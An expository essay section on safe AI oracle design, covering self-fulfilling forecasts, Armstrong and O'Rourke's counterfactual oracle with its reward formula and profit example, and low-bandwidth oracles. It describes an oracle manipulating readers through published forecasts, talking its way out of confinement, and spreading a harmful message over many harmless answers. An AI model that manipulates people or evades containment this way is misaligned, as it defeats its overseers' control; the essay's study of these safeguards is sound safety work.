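Ordinary text prediction doesn't reward an oracle for causing the bank to fail. The text it has to predict was written before training, often years before, so no output can change it. Byrnes calls this postdiction and recommends it for that reason. But a predictor that keeps learning while people use it can drift towards self-fulfilling forecasts without any agency. In Byrnes's example, people secretly watch a model's forecasts of share prices. They buy when it forecasts a rise, which pushes the price up, and do nothing when it forecasts a fall. Its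 forecasts of a rise therefore come true more often than its forecasts of a fall, and as training corrects its errors, it gradually stops forecasting falls.

Developers can prevent this by ending the model's learning before anyone uses it, as in microscope AI, or by keeping the results of people's decisions out of its later data. They can also tell the model what people saw and did, so that it learns the true cause of the price rise. If Byrnes's 2019 oracle became famous for curing cancer, it might answer a question about Alzheimer's by predicting what the famous oracle would say. As a simpler precaution, its interface would ask for a cure discovered by people with no access to any AI oracle.

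Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, turned the same idea into a training method, the counterfactual oracle. They assumed the worst about the system, that it wants as much reward as possible and could talk its way out of confinement if it had a reason to. In a small fraction of cases, chosen at random, a program hides the oracle's answer from everyone. The program waits to see what happens and then rewards the oracle for accuracy. In all other cases the oracle gets no reward and shuts down before people read the answer. If F is the quantity in question and o is the oracle's forecast, the reward can be

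R = −I × (F − o)²,

where I is 1 if the program hides the answer and 0 if it doesn't. The oracle gets the most reward on average by forecasting the value that F would have if nobody read the forecast. Manipulating readers gains it nothing, because it is never rewarded when it has any.

Their numerical example is a company that would make a profit of 6 if the oracle said nothing. Investors and customers respond to a published forecast, and the actual profit is then

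0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × o.

If the oracle publishes 6, the profit is 7.8, so the forecast is wrong. If it publishes 7.8, the profit rises to 8.88. The only forecast that comes true is 10.5, since 4.2 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. An oracle rewarded for the accuracy of its published forecasts would tend toward 10.5, which is accurate in large part because publishing it raises the profit. The counterfactual oracle would give 6. It would likewise put the bank's risk of failure at 10%, and the customers would stay calm.

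The remedy makes the oracle safer by making it answer a slightly different question. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small network on 26 such companies. Its error fell to zero when nobody saw the forecasts, but not when they were public, because each company's profit then came out 30% higher than forecast. Investors who want to know what profits will be after a forecast is published have to work out the effect of publication themselves.

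The method also needs answers that a program can check without human help. If people ask whether a treatment works, they have to arrange for a trial to go ahead even when the program hides the answer. They also can't ask a second oracle the same question, because the first would then predict a world in which people had read the second one's answer. If the program hides one answer in a hundred, the oracle learns from only one question in a hundred. The method removes a motive for manipulation, but it doesn't turn a human simulator into a direct translator, and it doesn't help with questions that nobody can ever check, such as whether the diamond is still in the vault when every camera shows a false image.

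### A small interface on a general predictor

An oracle built on a text predictor can be broadly capable even if its interface is very simple. If the predictor is the general part, a weak translator makes the system's ability inconvenient to use but doesn't remove it, and a later translator may make more of that ability usable.

An oracle that fails a dangerous task through one interface may succeed through another that takes almost no effort to write, just as a base model did better at mathematics when its solutions had to begin with "Alright". A fair test therefore has to use the best available methods for extracting answers, and allow for better ones that nobody has found yet.

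It also affects how much protection the oracle design gives. Several readers pointed out in 2012 that the tool in Karnofsky's two-step description becomes an agent when someone replaces the instruction to display the best action with an instruction to carry it out. The general part of the system, which was hard to build, stays the same. Even without that change, a user can do harm with a truthful answer. One commenter on *Dreams of Friendliness* imagined somebody asking a perfectly friendly oracle how to take over the world and getting an answer that would work.

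Limiting an oracle's possible answers is more effective than keeping the translator simple. Armstrong and O'Rourke also describe a low-bandwidth oracle, which can only choose from a list of answers its builders consider safe, such as "yes" and "no". One such answer is very unlikely to persuade anyone to do anything. But a patient user can still extract a lot of information, since twenty yes-or-no answers are enough to pick out one item from a list of a million. The oracle might also spread a harmful message over many harmless answers, unless its builders reward it for each answer separately and finish doing so before asking the next question. The same applies to two oracles that each supply half of a long answer.

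By contrast, a system built on a narrow predictor, such as a weather simulation with a general translator, loses its breadth when someone disconnects the translator. No prompt will get advice on persuasion out of a model of air pressure. Builders who want a limited oracle therefore have to limit the predictor, for example by training it only on biology, or control who can question it and who can copy its weights.
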